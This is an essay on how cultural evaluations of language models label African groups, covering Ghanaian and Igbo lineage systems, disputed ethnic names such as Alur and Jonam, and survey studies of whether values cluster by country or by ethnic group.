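# Testing language models on African cultures: what regional and "Black" labels hide

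## What flattening means and which labels cultural tests use

Large language models are programs that generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. *AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations across Africa are adopting them in health care, education and finance. Researchers have begun to ask how well the models understand the people who will rely on them. In a cultural test, researchers ask a model about a group's customs, rules or opinions and compare its answers with the group's own. They must also label the group, by continent, country, people or race. People grouped under a broader label can differ more from one another.

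Ghana's peoples, for example, differ on which parent determines a child's lineage, a group of kin who trace themselves to one ancestor. Among the Akan, the country's largest people, a child belongs to the mother's lineage. In the Ashanti kingdom, an Akan state, the title of king therefore passes to the king's sister's son, because, as Palomar College's *Descent Principles* explains, the king's own son is not a member of the ruling family group. The Ewe of the south-east trace descent through the father. The sociologist Nukunya, in *Some Bilateral Elements in Anlo Kinship*, describes at least fifteen clans among the Anlo, the most numerous Ewe-speaking people, with membership inherited from the father.

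When researchers ask people directly, the contrast between matrilineal and patrilineal peoples holds up only if the question is about descent. Tenkorang and Owusu (2024), in *Measuring Lineage*, surveyed 1,624 Ghanaian women who were or had been married. About 95% of the women from peoples that researchers class as matrilineal said they identified with the mother's line, and about 95% of those from patrilineal peoples (the Ewe, the Ga-Dangme and most northern groups) named the father's. Answers about inheritance were more mixed. Of the women from patrilineal peoples, 67% said they could inherit through the father's line and 30% said through both. This fits Nukunya's earlier account of the Anlo, whose daughters receive rights to use land and can pass the plots to their own children. A test question about descent therefore has a firm answer for each people, but a similar-sounding question about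 inheritance does not.

Flattening means giving the same or nearly the same answer for groups whose real answers differ. A model that says inheritance passes "through the mother" for both the Akan and the Ewe is flattening them. The opposite error, exaggeration, overstates how much group membership determines people's answers, for instance by denying that any Ewe woman inherits through her mother. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) attributes flattening to models' tendency to favour statistically frequent expressions over rare ones, so that what is frequent passes for what is culturally appropriate. The paper also criticises the evaluations, most of which rely on narrow and static definitions of culture.

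If a test asks about lineage once for the Akan and once for the Ewe, with a different correct answer each time, a model that says "mother" both times gets the Ewe question wrong, and readers of the results can see the flattening. *Through the Prism of Culture*, a 2025 evaluation of models on Indian subcultures, includes a question of this kind. A visitor from Punjab finds a married daughter living in her parents' home in Kerala, among the Nayar, a matrilineal community. All the models chose the right explanation, but the question was easy. The options were trouble in the marriage or a widely accepted custom, and a model could pick the second without knowing anything about the Nayar.

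If the test has a single question about "Ghana" and its answer key lists "mother" as correct, the same flattening model gets full marks, just as a model that knows both customs would.

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer. Asked about "Ghana", a model that knows both customs might answer "father", because patrilineal peoples are more common there, or say that it depends on the people. If the answer key has "mother", both answers are marked wrong. Such a key can arise unintentionally. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) built a test of everyday knowledge in Ghana and the United States with help from volunteers from both countries. Four to seven volunteers from each country checked each question, and at least three-quarters of them had to agree on an answer. If this rule were applied to a question about lineage, six Akan volunteers and one Ewe would make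 "mother" the accepted answer, with 86% agreement. With four Akan volunteers and three Ewe, no answer would reach the threshold and the question would be dropped. The Ewe answer would not survive in either case. Acquaye and colleagues warn that the majority's perspective may come to count as the "correct" answer.

### Knowledge tests and value tests

The lineage question belongs in a cultural knowledge test, which is a set of questions about what people in a community do, say or forbid. Members of that community decide the correct answers, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right.

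Opinions need a different method, because people from the same culture disagree with each other. A cultural value test compares a model's answers to questions about opinions or values with the answers people gave in a survey. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) illustrates why the comparison should cover the whole spread of answers. Some Danes oppose abortion, but the issue is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States, and the proportion of people who hold each view is characteristic of each country.

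Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, show how this works in practice. They took 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, a research programme that has put similar questions to people in more than 120 societies since 1981. For each question they asked the model to state what percentage it would give to each option, and they compared those percentages with each country's. For a question with N options the score is

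1 − W / (N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of the model's percentage one would have to shift, and over how many steps of the scale, to reproduce the country's answers. Say that 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country choose options one to four, and the model gives 20, 30, 30 and 20%. W is then 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A perfect match scores 1. The final score is the average over all questions.

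In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues did not tell the model which country to represent, so every country's score came from the same set of answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.79 against Egypt, one of the poorest matches. A model can evidently score fairly well even when its answers do not vary by country at all. This is partly because countries resemble each other. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, most correlations between the value profiles of the countries studied were between 0.7 and 0.95.

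A model could pass a test of cultural knowledge and fail a test of values, or the reverse. It might correctly state that Akan descent runs through the mother and Ewe descent through the father, yet give the same percentages when asked how adults in each group feel about equal inheritance for daughters. It might also reproduce a country's opinions on religion or work but fail questions about its lineages. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) also treats cultural knowledge and values separately, and counts sameness across groups as the failure in both. It offers a framework but no measurements, so how often models pass one test and fail the other remains open.

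### From continent to locality

The labels in published tests vary greatly in breadth, and *AfriNORM*'s is among the broadest. Its full title describes an evaluation "across African cultures", but all 65 questions in the pilot concern the norms of one people, the Yorùbá, who live mainly in south-western Nigeria. Gali and colleagues plan to add 20 other African languages and warn that their results may not apply to other cultures.

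The most influential regional label is probably "African-Islamic", a zone on the World Values Survey's cultural map. *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that the map places each society by two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the weight of religious doctrine. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. On the preliminary 2020 version, Ghana, Nigeria and Ethiopia appear in the same area as Qatar, Pakistan and Tajikistan. Societies close together on the map have similar averages on these two scales but may differ in lineage, marriage or greetings. The averages also hide differences within each country. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports the criticism that such maps treat nations as culturally homogeneous, though it still finds them useful for early work. Tests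 of language models still use the zone. *EthosGPT* (2025) covers "African-Islamic" in a single line of its results, which reports a good match on the traditional-secular scale and a moderate mismatch on the other.

Acquaye and colleagues label cultures by country in their Ghana-US test. When the questions contained Ghanaian cues, Llama3-70B, the strongest model they tried, chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time; with American cues, it chose the American answer 77% of the time. A narrower label does not guarantee better questions. BLEnD, a large collection of questions about everyday life, has a section on Northern Nigeria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports that this section includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish there, although people in Northern Nigeria do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

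Uzor and colleagues built their own test around an ethnolinguistic group, meaning people who share a named ethnic identity or a home language. Its 296 questions concern the Igbo, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. The test also distinguishes sub-communities, which are localities, clan areas or dialect areas with their own practices. In some runs the researchers told the model to answer as, say, a professor or a married woman from one of two Igbo states. They chose Imo because its speech is the reference point for standard Igbo and is well represented online, and Ebonyi because its dialect is not. A state is a rough stand-in for a sub-community, but the comparison allows for differences among the Igbo. However, the rule for accepting questions repeats the Ghanaian problem within a single ethnic group. The team changed or removed any item on which the native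 speakers could not agree, so a custom that differs between Imo and Ebonyi was unlikely to be included.

The levels also lack natural boundaries. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) counts 73 living indigenous languages in Ghana and treats Fante as one of the two main dialect groups of Akan, with at least six sub-dialects. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), which collected queries in several African countries, lists Fante as an ethnic group beside Ewe and Nzema. A test writer who wants to test at the ethnic level in Ghana has to decide whether that means Akan or Fante.

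"Black" is a racial label that cuts across all of these levels. It can include an Akan trader, an Ewe fisherman and an American whose family has lived in Chicago for generations, while leaving out many people in Egypt or Morocco. It also doesn't indicate which lineage a child joins.

Narrow labels may be harder for models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that models adjusted their answers in the right direction most reliably for countries far from English-speaking norms, including Kenya. They did worse with Britain, Canada and the United States, where the adjustment needed was smaller and more selective. If the same holds within Africa, a model could tell Kenya from Canada and still confuse two neighbouring peoples. The study compared countries, not peoples within them, so this is an extrapolation.

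### Which African countries the World Values Survey covers

A value test can only compare a model with people who have been interviewed. The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2022 and included eight African countries, half of them in North Africa: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. Ghana is missing, although it appears on the 2020 map, which uses data going back to 2005. A test that uses only wave 7 therefore cannot compare a model with Ghanaians, let alone with Akan and Ewe people separately. The survey also did not require national teams to translate the questionnaire into languages spoken by less than 15% of the population, so speakers of those languages may have had to answer in a language other than their own.

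The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, and work is planned through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. South Africa has finished its interviews. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond says the sample there is about three times the usual size because the country is diverse. Afrobarometer, a network that surveys African adults about their attitudes and experiences, is the better source for breadth within the continent. It completed surveys in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 (Afrobarometer, 2026).

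### Why the label matters in practice

Someone choosing a model for a clinic or a legal-advice line will probably see a score and a label, and may never read the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 64 of the 65 *AfriNORM* questions correctly in English. If that were reported as "98% on African cultures", a reader in Ghana's Volta Region could conclude that the model is fit for use among the Ewe, although none of the questions were about them. The score is an unreliable guide even for the Yorùbá. When Gali and colleagues put the same questions in Yorùbá, GPT-5 answered only 58 correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 86% to 52%. Many of the questions concern taboos and obligations, where a wrong answer can cause deep offence or get a person shunned.

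## What ethnography says about differences within African societies

The Akan and the Ewe trace descent differently, but within each people nearly everyone traces it the same way. Among the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria, the practice varies between communities. TalkBank's *Igbo Lineage Organization*, a teaching page, describes Igbo descent as patrilineal, with people who share a male ancestor eight to ten generations back living together and farming the land around their village. Most Igbo communities fit that description. But ethnographers, who spend long periods in the communities they study, have described two near the Cross River, at the eastern edge of Igbo country, where the mother's line controls most of the farmland.

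### Igbo descent along the Cross River

Ohafia has twenty-six villages and about 125,000 people. *Emergent Masculinities* (Mbah 2013) calls it the only matrilineal society among the Igbo. The anthropologist Philip Nsugbe set out its rules in a 1974 monograph. *Nigerian Matrifocal Societies in the Ethnographies of Daryll Forde, Simmon Ottenberg* (Ugwu 2017) compares that monograph with studies of two neighbouring societies.

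Everyone in Ohafia belongs to two descent groups, their father's and their mother's. The father's group holds the land on which its members build their houses. The mother's group owns the fields just beyond the houses and generally the distant fields too, including their oil palms and clay pits. If a man buys land and dies without building on it, the land goes to a member of his mother's group, usually his sister's son. The sister's son also has first claim on the dead man's movable goods.

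Afikpo, a group of twenty-two villages on the west bank of the river, was organized differently. Ottenberg (1968), in *Double descent in an African society*, called its system "double descent" because people belonged to both a father's group and a mother's group and got different things from each. The father's group determined where people lived, while matrilineal groups controlled about 85% of the farmland. That land passed down through women, but the senior man of each matrilineage ran it, and women had almost no authority over it. A model that assumes women control the land because it is inherited matrilineally would be wrong about Afikpo.

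The Yakö, a non-Igbo people of the same river region, also have double descent but reverse the rule for land. Ugwu's comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Community | Farmland | House sites | Money, livestock and other movables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohafia (Igbo) | Mostly the mother's line | Father's line | Mother's line, first the sister's son |
| Afikpo (Igbo) | About 85% the mother's line | Father's line | Elders of the mother's clan oversee the inheritance |
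| Yakö (not Igbo) | Father's line | Father's line | Mostly the mother's line |

The answer to "Who inherits among the Igbo?" depends on the community and the property. Kinship vocabulary also varies by community. In Ohafia, *ikwu* means a relative on the mother's side, while in Afikpo people add a word to specify the mother's or the father's side.

Ottenberg explains the Afikpo system through migration. Patrilineal Igbo families moved in over several centuries and conquered smaller matrilineal groups, but left the existing land system in place. They gained rights to matrilineal land by marrying local women, and went on living in patrilineal groups. The origin of the Ohafia system is less certain. In one story Nsugbe recorded, a man killed a fellow villager and was handed over by a kinsman on his father's side. His sister died in his place, so he left everything to her children. Mbah, a historian,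 thinks the Ohafia took over matriliny from non-Igbo neighbours between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Nsugbe rejected borrowing and pointed instead to the way people farmed. He also refused to call Ohafia a double descent society, even though it has both kinds of group, because the mother's line so clearly dominates. A test that asked whether Ohafia is matrilineal or double descent would be testing the model on a question that anthropologists disagree about.

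The rules have also changed over time. According to Mbah, Ohafia women were the main breadwinners until about 1900, and their political institutions were stronger than the men's. Between 1900 and 1920, under colonial rule and as missions spread, men came to dominate. *Ikwu Matri-clans Among the Afikpo Igbo* (Unya, 2018) describes an early period in Afikpo when parents favored their matrilineal relatives over their own children in training and inheritance, a preference that weakened with Christianity and Western influence. The 85% figure for farmland comes from a book almost sixty years old. It is good evidence that Afikpo differed from most of Igboland in the mid-twentieth century, but much weaker evidence about who inherits farmland there today.

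### The Alur and the people of the river

No one in these accounts doubts that the Ohafia are Igbo, but in north-western Uganda the group name itself is disputed. The Alur live in the hills west of the Nile, and people who call themselves Jonam, "people of the river", live below them along the bank. Both groups farmed, herded and hunted, though in different proportions, and only the Jonam had direct access to the fisheries. The Jonam also had their own dance, *njige*, and wrote the name Okello with an O where the highlanders preferred a U.

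In *The Illusion of Alur*, Browne traces the name "Alur" through a century of records. In 1875 a British officer on the river learned that the "Lour" lived in the hills further west. A few years later Emin Pasha, a Silesian-born official in Egyptian service, grouped hill and river people as "Alur", apparently because he found their languages, customs and looks similar. His reports reached far more readers than the earlier ones, and the colonial governments kept his label. In 1901 a river chief told an administrator that outsiders now applied the name to his people, but that the real Lurus were a large tribe inland, across the river.

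The British anthropologist Aidan Southall arrived in 1949 to study "the Alur and Jonam". He spent most of his roughly twenty months in or near the hills and only a few weeks by the river, where, according to his notes, people would accept no name except Jonam and Koc, the name of an old chiefdom. In the hills he relied on Peter Ringe, a teacher and politician who wanted the river people to count as Alur. Southall called them "lowland Alur" in his book *Alur Society* (1956). He also changed the label in the population figures he took from the 1948 census, which had counted 15,942 Jonam separately.

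In "The Illusion of Tribe" (1970), Southall argued that the tribes in the ethnographic literature are often "crystallizations at the wrong level", usually a level too large. Foreign observers had overlooked the smaller groups, repeated their predecessors' mistakes, or knowingly picked a misleading name because it was convenient. Europeans then used these names in governing, until the people concerned had no real choice but to accept them. Southall wanted anthropologists to stop describing separate, enclosed tribes and write about overlapping identities, several of which a person could hold at once. The essay hardly mentions the Alur, whom Southall had studied, but Browne argues that it grew out of his experience with them. Browne also notes that Southall never gave up the name, although he conceded late in life that these people did not usually call themselves Alur when he arrived.

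Southall recorded the distinction in his notebooks but removed it from his book, *Alur Society*, and later scholars followed the published version. An answer key based on the book could wrongly attribute highland customs to the river people, and a model that had learned about the region from such works would have little basis for distinguishing the two groups. The problem may persist in survey data. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) takes its Ugandan groups from Afrobarometer interviews and includes the Alur but not the Jonam. It uses only groups with at least fifty respondents, so there may have been too few Jonam to include.

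### How much colonial rule invented

Southall's essay was part of a wider shift away from the word "tribe". *Social Anthropology and Two Contrasting Uses of Tribalism in Africa* (Ekeh, 1990) reports that social anthropologists had by then more or less agreed to stop using it for Africa. *Talking about "Tribe"* (1997), a background paper from the Africa Policy Information Center (APIC) in Washington, explains that the word suggests a group with a single territory, language, government, religious tradition, kind of economy and set of customs. In real societies these boundaries almost never coincide. The Yoruba, for example, share a language but have an eight-century history of separate and sometimes warring city-states, and a single extended family can include several religions.

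Historians also asked whether colonial governments had made up some of the traditions they claimed to respect. The best-known argument that they did is Terence Ranger's essay on colonial Africa in *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), a collection he edited with Eric Hobsbawm. Ranger argued that officials wrote down flexible, debatable customs as ancient law and enforced them. Elders, chiefs and men often benefited, because officials asked them what the custom was.

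APIC's example is Zambia, where British administrators sorted people into a fixed number of tribes and attributed a character to each. They thought the Lunda, for instance, disliked regular work. Such stereotypes often affected who got a job. In Rwanda and Burundi, the colonial authorities made an existing distinction more rigid. *Talking about "Tribe"* explains that Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and lived among each other, and that a family could move between the groups over generations as its fortunes changed. Under German and then Belgian rule, officials treated the difference as racial, required people to carry ethnic identity cards and favoured the Tutsi.

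The main reply is that colonial rulers could not invent whatever they liked. The historian Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that officials governed through local chiefs, who needed people to obey them, and that a tradition nobody recognised did little to secure obedience. Some large identities also arose under African rulers. The Zulu took their common name and identity from a powerful state that formed in the early nineteenth century, before the British conquered it.

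The Jonam case also supports the reply. Although a British official made "Jonam" the name of a county in 1914 and Browne found no earlier written use of it, there is evidence that the distinction had local roots. Speakers of related languages from South Sudan to western Kenya also name people after the terrain they live on, and within about ten years of the county's creation a missionary reported that hill and river people had distinct names for each other and no wish to be counted together. From the 1940s the river people had practical reasons to insist on the difference. They wanted to recover land on the east bank, keep control of the fisheries and avoid the highland dynasty's authority. By the early 1960s each side had its own association in Kampala, and they argued about the difference in the letters pages of the *Uganda Argus*. Colonial paperwork helped to fix both names, the broad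 one through ethnography and the narrow one through the county and the census.

People used the narrower name, Jonam, for opposing political ends. The ruling family of Koc spoke of a Jonam people to claim the right to rule all of them, while its opponents used the word to recall a time when each small chiefdom ruled itself.

Colonial naming could also exaggerate differences. *Language, education and identity in Africa* (van Pinxteren, 2021) cites the Nigerian historian Asiwaju, who complained that dialects of one language had acquired separate names, making the continent look more divided than it was. An ethnic name in an old source may therefore be too broad or too narrow, and only the details of the case can settle which. On balance, the evidence favours "hardened" over "invented". Because people now use these names, fight over them and organise their lives partly around them, a test has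 to include them rather than drop them as pure fictions, without assuming that everyone under a name does the same things.

### The dispute over shared African values

One response to unreliable ethnic names is to look instead for values that all Africans share, and the usual candidate is Ubuntu. The word comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and means something like humaneness. People often explain it with the proverb "a person is a person through other people." Archbishop Desmond Tutu made the idea known around the world, and many writers now present it as a general African view of life, in contrast to Western individualism.

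The Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji objected to this sort of claim well before Ubuntu became famous. In *African Philosophy: Myth and Reality* (published in French in 1976), he criticized a way of writing that he called ethnophilosophy. Its model was *Bantu Philosophy* (1945), in which the Belgian missionary Placide Tempels derived a theory of existence from language and customs and attributed it to all Bantu-speaking peoples. Hountondji answered that a philosophy consists of arguments that particular people put forward and others can dispute. In his view, Tempels had constructed the system himself and then credited it to millions of people who had never stated it. Worse, the method assumed that everyone in an African society agreed, so there was no need to ask individuals what they thought.

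Ubuntu may name something real even if Hountondji's point is right. Interviews could check whether many people in southern Africa know the proverb and appeal to it when they criticise selfish behaviour. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they all put the community first, or that people in Senegal and Ethiopia share their philosophy. Survey evidence partly supports both sides. Van Pinxteren's 2019 study cites scores on which sub-Saharan countries differ less in collectivism than on two other value scales, but their collectivism scores still span 18 points out of 100. A test that marks "Africans value the community above the individual" as correct would treat a tendency as a rule.

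Van Pinxteren (2020), in *Culture and language*, reports an observation by the Ghanaian scholar Kwesi Kwaa Prah that two equally common clichés about Africa coexist despite contradicting each other. One is that Africa is practically a single country with a single culture, and the other is that it is a Tower of Babel, broken up into countless small groups. Van Pinxteren thinks both do harm, because the first denies differences that people live with every day and the second makes any common policy look hopeless.

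The image of Africa as a Tower of Babel rests partly on the often repeated claim that it has over 2,000 languages. Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue, lists 2,140, but van Pinxteren also found estimates of 1,500 and 1,055, and one of 700 from 1938. The figure depends on how one separates languages from dialects, and linguists have no agreed test for this. Ethnologue divides Oromo, which more than 37 million people in Ethiopia speak, into four languages, but counts English as one, even though speakers of some varieties can barely understand each other. Prah calculated that thirty-nine languages would be enough to reach 90% of Africans, counting the second and third languages they speak.

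The historian Jan Vansina argued that Africa had a limited number of large traditions, rather than a single one or an endless number. They included an Ethiopian tradition, a tradition of the central African rainforest and at least six in West Africa. He held that colonial conquest had overthrown them by about 1920, leaving little of them except the languages. Van Pinxteren, in *African Identities*, adopts this view as a starting point. Vansina's list is a useful warning against both extremes, but it would be a poor set of labels for a test, since by his own account the traditions no longer govern people's lives.

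### Finer labels without uniform tribes

Replacing "Africa" with a list of peoples such as the Igbo, Yoruba, Zulu and Alur would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale. The list would assign one descent rule to Ohafia and its patrilineal neighbours, and would treat the highlanders' position in the Jonam dispute as correct. It could also do more harm than the "Africa" label, because a score for "Igbo culture" suggests that the test's designers have taken care over differences.

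This reflects a more general objection that finer labels essentialise, treating a culture as a fixed nature that determines what each member thinks and does. Van Pinxteren's 2021 dissertation avoids this problem with a definition that draws on the psychologists Peterson and Barreto. It holds that members of a culture share knowledge of what counts as normal, but need not agree with it or live by it. An Ohafia man can know that his sister's son is his customary heir and still want his land to go to his daughter. He is no less Ohafia, and a model that predicted his wishes from the custom would overstate the custom's influence on him.

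A designer should therefore ask separately about custom ("What does custom say should happen to a man's fields?"), practice ("What happened to the fields in your family?") and opinion ("What should happen to them?"). If people disagree even about the custom, the designer should keep each answer and record who gave it. Given the changes Unya describes, answers in Afikpo might well vary with people's age and their ties to the church.

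Each answer also needs a place and a period. "The Igbo inherit through the father" could become "In Ohafia, as Nsugbe described it in 1974, unbuilt land that a man had bought went to his sister's son." That is a safe statement about the past, but to write a question about the present, the designer has to ask people in Ohafia now. The ethnography is still valuable because it shows which places are likely to differ and on what.

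Respondents should be able to name their own group, and to name more than one. APIC notes that many people in Zambia trace their families to several ethnic groups, and that a Tonga surname is no guarantee that someone speaks Tonga. A person on the Albert Nile might answer Koc, Jonam, Alur or Ugandan, depending on who is asking and why. If the form has a single box marked "Alur", its designer has unknowingly chosen one of these identities for the respondent.

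Letting people name themselves is different from letting them judge how distinct they are. Van Pinxteren warns that people everywhere will insist they are nothing like those in the neighbouring village, and concludes that no study of culture can rely on such self-descriptions. That conclusion is too sweeping for a knowledge test, since villagers can reliably report who inherited an uncle's fields. But his warning is a good reason to ask each village how its own fields are inherited and compare the answers, rather than ask villagers how different their neighbours are.

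### Where to stop dividing

Just as the label "Igbo" can hide how Ohafia differs from other Igbo groups, "Ohafia" may hide differences among its twenty-six villages and among the lineages within each village. Critics of finer labels can fairly ask where to stop dividing groups. The place to stop is where a further split would no longer change the answers that matter for the use in question.

Suppose a legal-advice service in south-eastern Nigeria wants to test whether a model gives correct answers about who inherits farmland. Researchers ask people in two Ohafia villages and a nearby patrilineal town. In this invented example, 88% of people in the first village name the sister's son, compared with 85% in the second and 4% in the town. Treating the villages and the town as one group would produce wrong advice for some people, so the test needs one label for the villages and another for the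 town. Separating the two villages would double the work without changing the advice. If the service later added questions about marriage and the villages' answers differed, it would need to separate the villages for those questions only.

Which differences matter depends largely on what the model is for. A clinic that wants a model to explain malaria tablets in Igbo doesn't need to know who owns the oil palms, but it may well need to know which dialect its patients speak. A dialect map would be more useful to that clinic than a map of descent rules, and the two need not match. *African Identities* reports that peoples with different languages often share a culture in Africa, and that speakers of one language sometimes have different cultures. A designer can also merge groups according to purpose. If two peoples give the same answers to every question that matters, one label can serve for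 both, even if they would never describe themselves as one people.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows whether a split changes the answers until someone has asked. Random sampling won't reliably find the exceptions. Ohafia's 125,000 people are about one in 240 of the roughly 30 million Igbo speakers, so a random sample of 240 would include one of them on average and often none. The designer has to look for exceptions, first in the places where ethnographers have reported a difference and then in a few where nobody has. A small pilot in each would show whether a difference exists today.

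Test designers should be careful about leaving out small groups. Ohafia would barely change the average score for the Igbo, but a widow's son there who asks a chatbot about his late uncle's land would still get the wrong answer. The broad label may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but a family can lose its fields over a mistake about inheritance, so tests on that subject should cover the exceptions that ethnographers have already found.

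## Choosing the groups: how values vary between and within African countries

Ethnographers usually study one community at a time. A test designer can learn from their work about the rules for farmland in Ohafia, but not whether the Akan and the Ewe differ enough in their opinions on religion, authority or women's rights to need separate labels rather than just "Ghana". To find out, researchers have to ask many peoples in many countries the same questions, as the large surveys do. Since 2012, psychologists and economists have used those surveys to study whether values in Africa follow national borders or ethnic lines, and their answers seem contradictory at first.

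### Do values cluster by country?

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, reasoned that if a country has its own culture, people in its different regions should answer value questions more like one another than like people abroad. They averaged the answers to 26 World Values Survey questions, several of them about what parents should teach their children, for each of 299 administrative regions in 28 countries around the world. They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the two most similar regions, then the next most similar, until all of them are on one tree. The analysis doesn't use information about which country a region belongs to, so a branch that holds all of Ghana's regions and no others is evidence that Ghanaians have values in common.

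Van Pinxteren, who reports the African part of the results, counts 64 regions in seven sub-Saharan countries. Of these, 58 (91%) grouped with the other regions of their own country, including all ten in Ghana and all nine in South Africa. The six exceptions were three of Burkina Faso's thirteen regions and three of Zambia's nine. Minkov and Hofstede concluded that national culture is a meaningful idea even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew the borders with little regard for the people living there.

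Van Pinxteren accepted the logic but objected to using regions as the units. Governments draw regional borders for political reasons, and those borders need not follow the boundaries between peoples. Small, fairly homogeneous Rwanda contributed twelve regions, while large, diverse Ethiopia contributed five. If two peoples disagree about everything but each lives half in the north of a country and half in the south, the northern and southern averages will both equal the national one, and the regions will cluster perfectly despite the disagreement.

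In the 2019 study, van Pinxteren therefore repeated the exercise with ethnolinguistic groups, using Afrobarometer interviews from 2014 and 2015 in 35 countries. Van Pinxteren sorted respondents mostly by the ethnic community they named, kept groups with at least fifty respondents, and adjusted each group to match the national mix of ages and sexes. Because Afrobarometer asks more about democracy and government than about values, van Pinxteren used only the 32 questions whose country averages correlated at least loosely with published value scores. These include whether women should be able to lead, whether people must always obey the government, whether respondents would mind neighbours of another religion, and how well the president is doing.

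The 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one group had 187 groups in all, of which 126 (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country. Botswana's nine groups formed a single cluster with no groups from other countries, while Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters. Uganda's fourteen were spread over nine clusters, with at most three in any one cluster. Van Pinxteren concluded that no one pattern holds for the continent, or even for its regions.

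The figure of 67.4% is less reliable than it looks. It counts only the groups in each country's largest cluster, so it includes one Zambian group that shared its cluster with no other Zambian group, but leaves out a second cluster of four Mozambican groups. It also depends on what the survey treats as a group. In the 2021 dissertation, van Pinxteren complains that Afrobarometer's categories are uneven, because they divide the small country of Lesotho into many groups that barely differ but treat the Akan, nearly half of Ghana's population, as one. It is therefore unsurprising that Lesotho's seven groups cluster together. Without Lesotho, Botswana and Madagascar, the three countries that van Pinxteren describes as dominated by one ethnolinguistic group, the count falls to 104 of 165 groups, or 63%.

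Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021), in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, then used Afrobarometer data and found much stronger clustering by country. They compared 85 ethnolinguistic groups in 25 countries, each with at least 100 respondents, on attitudes to gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, authority and the place of religion in society. Only three groups (3.5%) stayed outside their national cluster under every clustering method they tried. No ethnolinguistic group formed a cluster across a national border. For example, the Yoruba of Benin did not cluster with the Yoruba of Nigeria, nor did the Ewe of Togo cluster with the Ewe of Ghana.

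Minkov and colleagues also found that the groups within a country were more alike where income per person was higher (a correlation of −0.54) and less alike where more men worked in farming (0.64). They conclude that economic development reduces ethnic differences. That may be right, but a comparison of 25 countries cannot establish it. A correlation of −0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation between countries unexplained, and the same pattern would appear if countries whose peoples were already similar had grown rich more easily.

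### Why the studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from using regions, because a region that mixes several peoples will tend to have an average close to the national one. In the five countries that appear in both the 2012 and the 2019 study, 87% of the regions clustered by country, but only 63% of the ethnolinguistic groups did. The questions also differed, so the choice of unit may not account for the whole gap.

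Van Pinxteren's study and the one by Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel both sorted Afrobarometer respondents by ethnolinguistic group, so regions cannot explain why their results differ. The difference probably comes at least partly from the questions they used. Van Pinxteren included questions about the president's performance, the direction of the country and whether members of parliament listen, and people's answers to these depend on who is in power. For instance, the Kikuyu of Kenya formed their own cluster, and Kenya's president at the time, Uhuru Kenyatta, was a Kikuyu. The analysis may have measured satisfaction with the government as well as lasting values. Opinions on homosexuality or the role of religion are less likely to change with an election. If that is the explanation, both results can be correct, and a test about government needs finer labels than a test about gender roles.

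The minimum group size also matters. Minkov and colleagues required at least 100 respondents per group, so they mostly compared large peoples. They kept an average of 3.4 groups per country, against 7.2 in van Pinxteren's sub-Saharan sample. Smaller peoples may differ more from the national average, for example because they live in remote areas. Their averages also have more sampling error, which would scatter them across clusters even if they held the same views as everyone else. Either effect would make national cultures look weaker at a threshold of 50.

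Finally, cluster analysis shows which groups are nearest to each other, but not how near they are. Suppose two peoples in each of two countries answer a yes-or-no question. If 52% and 54% say yes in one country and 58% and 60% in the other, the peoples cluster by country although all four nearly agree. They also cluster by country if the figures are 10% and 30% in one and 70% and 90% in the other, despite a 20-point gap within each country. The method can also group peoples from distant countries in ways that would make poor categories for a test. In the 2019 analysis, the Igbo shared a cluster with the Bemba of Zambia, and the Ibibio of south-eastern Nigeria shared one with Eswatini.

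Van Pinxteren's later dissertation shows how much the clusters leave out. It estimates scores for more than 200 groups on four value scales that run from roughly 0 to 100. Ghana's Akan and Dagomba fell into the same cluster in 2019, but the Akan score 84 and the Dagomba 39 on indulgence versus restraint, a scale of how freely people feel they may enjoy life. On individualism versus collectivism, Ghana's four largest peoples are all within ten points of each other.

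By contrast, the cluster analysis put the Acholi and Lango of Uganda and the Luo of Kenya, who speak similar languages, in three different clusters, although their scores differ by no more than 14 points on any of the four scales. Among Kenya's own peoples, the largest gaps run from 26 to 58 points, depending on the scale. On these figures, a Kenyan Luo may have more in common with an Acholi across the border than with some other Kenyans. For the Sotho, though, the border seems to matter a good deal. Those in South Africa score 33 on indulgence, while the population of Lesotho scores −1 (the estimates are indirect, so they can fall below zero). Van Pinxteren reached these scores by linking Afrobarometer questions to older value scales through the World Values Survey, and accepted groups with as few as 39 respondents. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though a gap of 45 points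 is harder to dismiss.

### How much of the variation lies between groups

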